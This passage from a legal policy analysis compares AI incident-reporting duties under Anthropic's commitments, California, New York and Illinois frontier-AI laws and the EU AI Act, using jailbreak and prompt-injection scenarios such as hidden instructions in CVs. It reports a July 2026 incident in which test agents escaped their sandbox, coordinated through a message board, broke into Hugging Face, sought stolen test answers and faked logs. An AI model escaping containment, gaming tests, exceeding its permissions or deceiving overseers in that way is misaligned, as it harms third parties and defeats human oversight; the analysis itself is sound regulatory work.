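The main development since then is the Frontier Model Forum's proposal of a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is an industry body that counts Anthropic among its founders. Its rating grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. This suggests that the approach is gaining support in the industry, but the Forum's rating is still a proposal. It is too early to say that the industry has adopted the CJS scale, or that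 a given level has any legal effect.

### What Anthropic promised the government

On June 30, the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced a set of commitments to the US government. When it identifies "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", it will quickly investigate them and notify the appropriate officials. It will also:

- share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them
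- send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them
- take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities
- give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security

The promise to notify doesn't set a deadline in hours, name the agency, list what a notice must contain, or define "significant". Anthropic didn't tie the word to its own scale, for instance by promising to report everything at level 2 or above. It did tie repairs to the scale, promising to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and a program through which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

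The promises don't appear to be legally binding. Anthropic describes the industry standard it wants to build with the government as voluntary, and the framework in the president's June 2 executive order is voluntary too. The Commerce Department did write in its June 26 letter that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but the department didn't elaborate. When Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, but didn't make notification a condition.

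Anthropic would still take a considerable risk by breaking its word. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The government could presumably send another private letter and again give Anthropic only hours to comply. Other developers made no such promise in this agreement, but they have seen what happened. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a licensing regime in practice.

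The threat of suspension may make companies cooperate, but it doesn't establish what they should report. A cautious developer might send the government every minor finding to avoid a second suspension, while another might not report a jailbreak for fear of losing its product. Anthropic says that strong regulation should turn these commitments into rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. State laws already set some reporting thresholds, but the government didn't base its June action on them.

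Anthropic's promise may not have covered Amazon's finding. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and the demonstrated outputs would rate level 0 on its own scale, so it could reasonably have decided that it had nothing significant to report. The government, which had heard about the same finding from Amazon, thought it serious enough to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model.

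## Critical safety incidents under US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. All three laws use the same narrow definition of the term. Three of its four categories apply only after a death, an injury or losses of more than a billion dollars. The Fable 5 jailbreak, which led the federal government to restrict the model, would not have qualified.

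### Who must report, to whom and by when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Their final texts are the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Many of the Illinois obligations begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the section on incident reports has no later start date.

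The duty to report falls on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that only builds a product on somebody else's model doesn't have to report, so the duty excludes most businesses that might suffer a prompt injection.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
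|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
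| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to report.

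A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states must also ask on their reporting forms whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to describe the technique an attacker used or say whether it still works. Adding information later is optional.

The reports are exempt from public-records laws, though the states can share them with other parts of government. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can also submit reports confidentially through California's portal.

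### The four categories

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
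- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them; or evading the control of its developer or user.

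The threshold for loss of control is much lower, because one injury is enough. Suppose an email with planted instructions makes an AI agent start a conveyor belt in a warehouse, and a worker breaks an arm. The model's developer might have to report this, even though another company runs the warehouse. However, the laws don't define loss of control, and the developer could argue that the model was never out of control, because the attacker was controlling it. An agent that destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone would fall below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

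If the broken arm does count, the states' deadlines differ considerably. Suppose the developer learns enough at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday. If that Monday also counts as the day it discovered the incident, its report to California is due by March 16. But if the same agent runs other warehouses and could injure someone there at any moment, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

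The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer, so it rarely fits a jailbreak, in which the user deceives the model. A prompt injection could fit better. For example, planted text might make an agent working inside an AI company switch off its own logging and tell the staff that everything is normal. The reason for the deception doesn't matter under these laws, so an attacker's involvement wouldn't rule out a report. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

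### Four events that would not qualify

Most prompt injections and jailbreaks fail the definition for lack of harm, but the missing element isn't always the same:

| Event | Closest category | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An injection leaks an insurer's customer files | Catastrophic harm | Damage above the threshold |
| Intruders use a jailbroken model to break into companies | Catastrophic harm | Damage above the threshold, and perhaps the lack of human oversight |
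| A jailbreak yields only text | Catastrophic harm | Any resulting harm |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Weights | Death or bodily injury |

The weights category doesn't apply because the insurer's files, however sensitive, are not model weights. The insurer may have to notify a data protection authority and thousands of customers even though the model's developer doesn't have to report anything to these three states. A leak of extremely valuable trade secrets might come closer to being a critical safety incident, since the laws cover intangible property. But the loss would have to exceed $1 billion, and the agent would have to have acted without meaningful human oversight.

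The laws don't specify whose oversight counts toward that condition. In GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude, the spies chose the targets and made the main decisions, so a developer could argue that they were supervising the model and that the attack fell outside the definition. Lawmakers are unlikely to have meant a criminal's supervision to count in a developer's favor, but the argument would rarely matter because few intrusions cause a billion dollars in damage.

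A jailbreak that yields only text isn't reportable, even if someone uses a universal jailbreak to obtain expert-level instructions for a biological weapon. There is certainly a risk, but the catastrophic harm category requires harm to have resulted, so the developer doesn't have to report the jailbreak until somebody uses the instructions to cause harm. If the same information is already public in a similar form, the output doesn't count as a catastrophic risk.

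The most worrying gap concerns stolen model weights. Under these laws, a developer has to report the theft only after it results in an injury, and by then it may be impossible to show that the stolen copy was involved. A developer can ban an account or block a jailbreak, but it can't take back a copied model. The thief can run the copy where the developer can't monitor it, and can train it to stop refusing requests.

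The whistleblower chapter of California's law contains a broader definition, which also counts a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, so it doesn't create a duty to report. But such an employee could lawfully tell the Attorney General about a theft that the company had kept quiet if they had reasonable cause to believe that the theft showed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

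### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No outside attacker had jailbroken them or planted instructions for them. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure how well its models could hack.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had been leaving messages for one another in a shared software service since May. They used previously unknown flaws to get online, then looked for the answers to the test they were taking. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700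 joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and the company connected it to the breach on July 20. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21. The company later said that the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the incident hadn't affected OpenAI customers' data.

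Part of the incident resembled a prompt injection, though without an attacker. An agent hesitated because its task didn't cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. Like the accountant's assistant with the stranger's email, it trusted an instruction from a source with no authority. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

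### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Only California's law was in force at the time. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the definition that all three states share. Nobody died or suffered an injury, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, so only the deception category remained. They go through it element by element:

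- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena were writing, no public account said whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** This was arguably met. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
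- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties. Most improvements in a model's capabilities also raise the potential consequences of its actions.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception for evaluations more broadly, to cover the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favors Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it exempts only deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out.

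The case for a report has since become stronger. In late August, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is much better evidence of deception than breaking out of a test environment, because developers use the logs to check what their agents have done.

The risk element may also be easier to meet than Arnold and Llerena suggest. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The deception category requires the incident to demonstrate a higher risk, not to cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI publicly called the breach a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. The company might have some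 difficulty reconciling that statement with a claim that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

California's officials took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, and the article doesn't say which element he thought was missing. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach.

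The evidence needed to decide whether OpenAI had to report may have arrived only after the deadline. If the company discovered the incident on July 20, it had until August 4 to report it, three weeks before the findings about the faked logs came out. OpenAI could have examined its own logs sooner, but Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is fair. Reports are meant to produce information about risk and deception, and here a developer must already have that information to know whether a report is due.

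The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena list questions it might not have answered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went unnoticed and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered several of these voluntarily in August. It admitted that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. It also said that its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning hadn't been running on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of that system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

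OpenAI still chose what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13, and that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may know more.

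### Reporting what would change the view of risk

Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting depend on which information is "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They mean events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if no harm followed. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

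This test would sort the four events above differently. An ordinary leak of customer files through a prompt injection would probably not need a report to an AI regulator, because such leaks are a known risk. A jailbreak that produced a rude poem would not need one either. The theft of a frontier model's weights clearly would, as would the first large espionage campaign to use a jailbroken model and a universal jailbreak that gave expert-level help with weapons.

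A test based on surprise is hard to apply because a developer would have to judge what would surprise other people. After the July breach, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED. OpenAI could have cited that as proof that the breach was not unexpected. Arnold and Llerena's other criteria would still have covered the breach, because the agents showed advanced hacking ability and OpenAI's containment failed. But if surprise were the only criterion, a company could avoid reporting an accident by showing that it had predicted it.

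The test also changes over time. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will matter less once people understand them, and they want a regulator with the power to revise the list. That seems necessary, because a company facing a fine of up to $3 million needs to know in advance what it has to report, and "whatever would change our minds" is too vague. A regulator could replace it with a concrete list that includes, for example, any theft of weights, any unauthorized access to another organization's systems and any jailbreak above a set severity.

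There is a reasonable case for narrow reporting triggers. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If an emergency office received reports of every jailbreak and every odd event in testing, it might overlook the one that needed an urgent response. Narrow categories are also easier to enforce, at least when they depend on visible facts such as an injury. Smaller developers would not have to assess every event, and avoiding burdens on smaller companies is one of the aims in SB 53's findings.

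But reports triggered by harm mostly cover events that the state would learn about from the news anyway. Officials would hear about 50 deaths without a report, although the report might tell them that an AI model was involved. SB 53's findings also say that reports should alert authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks", and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The theft of a model is surely a high-risk event, even if the model hasn't hurt anyone yet.

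The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the effort a report takes depends on what it must contain. A developer that had to provide only a date, a reason and a short statement could report ten times as many events without much trouble. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a simple notice while they are still dealing with an incident, and a fuller account afterward or when officials ask for one. They also suggest using periodic reports for events that don't need a quick response, and letting companies combine and anonymize some of them. The 24-hour reporting duty could stay limited to threats to life.

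California could already receive some of this information through risk summaries. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. OpenAI's next summary after the breach could have covered the risk that agents escape from tests. But the summaries cover only what the company chooses to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to make its risk assessment less thorough if a duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum for it.

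### Proposed changes and federal law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, which brought some key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including more information after a critical safety incident. New York might therefore be able to require details such as the attack technique without passing another law.

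Some of the pressure to change California's law now comes from the industry. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts by their own models within days of the Hugging Face case. Neither that case nor the other breakouts triggered the law.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats", which is only partly true of the reporting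 duty.

No state has yet had to publish figures. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. These reports will contain only anonymized, combined information. If California's first report shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened, nothing met the threshold or companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

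Congress has considered a broader definition. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024, would have defined AI safety incidents and AI security incidents separately, both by increased risk rather than completed harm. A technique that made it easier for an outsider to manipulate a model and compromise a system could have counted, so many prompt injections would have qualified. But reporting to the bill's public database would have been voluntary, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

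The federal government could also displace the state rules. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order alone doesn't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 on July 6 that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

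All three states can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of their own reporting requirements, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also required independent audits. A weaker federal standard would replace the state duties only if Congress chose to override them.

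## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, one person's unplanned hospital stay can be enough to make an event a reportable "serious incident", so the Act covers many more events than the three US state laws, which define incidents narrowly. Like those laws, though, it generally requires reporting only after harm has occurred, and one of its two reporting duties probably won't apply to anything before December 2027.

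### Who reports to whom

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, or if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold.

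| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Report goes to | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
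| Applies from | In practice, probably December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |

Most of the products in the earlier cases fall outside Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. An office assistant such as Copilot isn't high-risk merely because it can read confidential email. If a prompt injection made it leak an insurer's files, only the developer of the underlying model might have to report the incident under the Act.

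The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also been responsible for receiving Article 73 reports when one company or group of companies developed both the model and the system built on it. A frontier developer that sells its own recruitment tool would report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar tool on another company's model would report to a national authority. The AI Office also receives reports about high-risk systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Reports about systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products mostly still go to national authorities, even if one company made both the model and the system.

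### When the duties apply

These changes come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers separated it from the proposals on the GDPR and NIS2 and passed it first, so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline of August 2, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations now start on December 2, 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the regulation that delayed them postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. The copy of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026 as the article's starting date.

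Read literally, the duty to report is already in force, but it probably has no effect yet because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 supports this conclusion. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward. This exemption covers any listed system on sale today.

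The exemption could last a long time. If a company starts selling a recruitment system in 2027 and never redesigns it, it can still sell copies in 2030 without ever having to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption may be shorter for systems built on language models, since vendors often replace the underlying model. A lot of money is likely to depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

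The Omnibus did not change Article 55, which has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The AI Office has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

### The four harms and the deadlines

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
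- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticized many of these terms as vague. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, is meant to clarify them. Under the draft, harm to health is serious if it puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys patient records that nobody can reconstruct. So if a prompt injection made a hospital's AI system delete its patient records, a good backup could keep the disruption from counting as irreversible.

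The Commission's guidance would count only infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale, although the Act doesn't require an infringement of those rights to be serious. For property, the guidance says the damage should make a thing unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. This test is much easier to apply to a lift than to a customer database, which has no purchase price, or to money that an AI agent sends to a thief.

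The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries. A provider that doesn't know enough by the deadline can send an incomplete report first.

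A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

No final guidance seems to have appeared. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that already includes the Omnibus dates. The Commission's interpretations could therefore change before any provider has to rely on them.

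### A flaw becomes reportable when it causes harm

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency text messages, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. A researcher shows that instructions planted in one message can push other people's messages down the queue. The provider now knows that its system is dangerously easy to manipulate, but Article 73 does not require it to report this because nobody has been harmed.

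A month later, someone exploits the flaw in a real attack, and a dispatcher notices the strange ranking and corrects it. The ranking was briefly wrong, but there is still no serious incident. The Cyber Resilience Act might already require a report of an actively exploited vulnerability, if the system is a product under that law.

On the third occasion, nobody notices, an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, and the patient spends an extra week in hospital. The provider now has at most 15 days to report the incident, or 10 if the patient dies.

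A reporting duty that starts this late serves its purpose poorly. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened the consultation, lists detecting risks early as the first aim of Article 73. The ambulance service's provider could have given the warning two stages earlier. A report after the harm comes too late for the first patient, but it can still protect other ambulance services that use the same system.

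Leaks of personal data are a partial exception. The third harm is an infringement of a legal obligation, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If poor security let an injection leak thousands of people's files from a high-risk system, the leak might itself be a serious incident, even before anyone misused the files. But a leak doesn't prove that the security was inadequate, and the draft's requirement of large-scale interference would exclude most small leaks.

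### Whether an attack is foreseeable misuse

The draft guidance would also limit causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It would exclude incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors by users. The draft doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injections, so it is debatable whether either one falls within this limit.

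The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse fairly broadly, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not require the behavior to be innocent.

For a jailbreak by the user, the case for foreseeability is that every developer of a chatbot knows people will try. Developers hire testers to do it before release. The Omnibus also supplies a useful precedent. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or of children, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Recital 12 tells providers to take into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". So in one part of the Act, at least, lawmakers regard some jailbreaks as foreseeable. (Under that ban, which began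 to apply on December 2, 2026, providers must correct misuse they observe or learn of. It doesn't create a general duty to report misuse to an authority.)

A provider could reply that the recital concerns only the new bans. If foreseeable misuse had always included defeating the safeguards, lawmakers would hardly have needed to say so. A person who spends a week getting past a refusal has made a deliberate choice, and it seems odd to treat the result as a malfunction. If all jailbreaks are foreseeable because people always try them, the foreseeability limit excludes almost nothing.

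The recital suggests a workable compromise. Bypassing a safeguard through the ordinary chat window would be foreseeable, even if nobody had predicted the exact words, while retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing would not be. This distinction depends on facts a provider can usually establish. It also avoids the awkward result of judging each technique separately, which would make familiar jailbreaks reportable but not entirely new ones, the kind authorities would most want to hear about.

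An injection by a third party is easier to bring within the limit. The ambulance service used its system as the provider intended, and the attacker was not a user in the ordinary sense. The draft's exclusion concerns mistakes by users, so there may be no need to ask about misuse. The Omnibus also lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems address. It would be strange to treat such attacks as unforeseeable when the Act requires protection against them.

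The European Commission proposes to test causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Here, the ambulance would have arrived on time if the system had ignored the planted text. This weakens the provider's best argument, that the attacker caused the harm and not the system. The provider would have a better defense if its manual had told customers not to connect the system to messages from the public and the ambulance service had done so anyway, although an authority could still ask how foreseeable that was.

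The test becomes harder to apply when an instruction passes through several AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming a single agent and a single cause. If one company's agent summarizes a message and another's acts on the summary, any resulting harm might have required both agents. Both providers might then have to report, if both systems are high-risk, or each might wait for the other to do so.

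### The Code of Practice

The draft guidance leaves general-purpose models to other documents. In it, the Commission notes that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and that a model is not a system until someone builds it into one. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with Article 55.

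The reporting rules are in the Code's Commitment 9. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

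The first deadlines mostly match Article 73, with two days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Code adds a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights by a thief or by the model itself. A signatory would have to tell the AI Office about stolen weights within days, whereas the US state laws would not require a report until someone was injured.

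A jailbreak that only produces text doesn't fit this category, even if the text is dangerous, because nobody has breached anything. A jailbreak that helps someone break into a company, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, fits much better. Anthropic had signed the Code by then, so it had a strong reason to report the campaign to the AI Office within five days of detecting it, at least if any victim was in the EU. Anthropic told authorities about the campaign but didn't say which ones, so the AI Office may have been among them.

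It is less certain whether prompt injections count as serious incidents. EchoLeak would not have counted, because nobody is known to have exploited it. If a criminal had used it to steal 3,000 insurance files, that would have been a cybersecurity breach, and the model would have been involved because it followed the planted instructions. The developer might still argue that a theft from one customer was not serious enough, or that the fault lay in how the assistant displayed its answers. The second argument is weaker, because the Code is concerned with the model's involvement, and a model can be involved without being the only thing at fault.

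The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that the reporting rules are unsettled. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. They consider it reportable but warn that similar breaches in the future may not be. Küsters, however, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts the testing of AI before it goes on the market.

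The exemption makes sense for failures that stay inside a laboratory, but it is harder to justify when the agents being tested break into another company that never agreed to take part. If Küsters is right, the Act has a gap for some of the most serious incidents, because developers test their most capable models before release and may switch off safeguards to do so.

The Commission also asks developers for information beyond what they choose to send. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, according to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety and security practices in response. Either the first reports did not answer these questions or some incidents had not been reported.

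### Text hidden in applicants' CVs

Suppose a small Dutch company sells a recruitment system built on a large developer's general-purpose model. The system first goes on sale in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. A Spanish supermarket chain uses it to rank 2,000 applicants and interviews the top 100.

In the first version of the case, 30 applicants hide a line in their CVs asking the system to rank them highly. It does, and 30 honest applicants lose their interviews. The system has malfunctioned and people have lost a real opportunity, but the loss doesn't clearly match any of the four harms. The European Commission's recruitment examples all concern people excluded because of their gender or ethnicity, and losing an interview to someone who cheated is not discrimination. Probably nobody has to report it under either article. The chain should still tell the Dutch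 company so that it can fix the problem.

In the second version, the system compares CVs in batches, and several contain hidden instructions to reject women. It rejects 600 women before anyone notices, which is discrimination on a large scale. The chain's own staff chose whom to interview, but that only makes the causation indirect. The draft includes an almost identical example, in which an employer considers only the candidates who pass an AI system's first check.

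Foreseeability shouldn't be a serious obstacle. The chain involved the system's intended use, and hidden text in CVs was familiar enough by December 2025 to appear in the NCSC's post on prompt injection. A recruitment company should therefore have anticipated it by 2028.

If the chain's staff discover the rejections on Monday, March 6, 2028, they should tell the Dutch company and the authorities by Tuesday. The company must report to the Spanish market surveillance authority as soon as it thinks its system was probably the cause, and no later than March 21 if the 15-day limit runs from the chain's discovery. If the same thing happened at the chain's stores in three EU countries, the incident might be a widespread infringement, which would move the deadline to March 8.

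Article 73 forbids changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until the provider has informed the authorities, and the draft counts software updates and altered logs among such changes. The company should therefore notify the authority before it installs a fix to block hidden text, and keep a copy of the old version. In the meantime, the chain can protect applicants by having people read the CVs. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

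Article 55 applies to the model's developer, but only the Dutch company and the supermarket chain know what happened. The developer may learn of it through the reporting channel that the Code requires, or under its contract with the Dutch company. (The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the Dutch company needs in order to comply.) Once the developer knows, it should report to the AI Office within 15 days under the Code, because its model followed the planted text and large-scale discrimination resulted. The developer may fairly object that the Dutch company chose to put many strangers' CVs into one prompt, but it should still send the report and include that choice as part of the cause.

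The five-day deadline probably wouldn't apply, since nobody gained access to data or systems. It might apply if the hidden text had made the system send other applicants' CVs to an outside address. The chain would then also have to consider notifying the data protection authority under the GDPR.

### Avoiding duplicate reports

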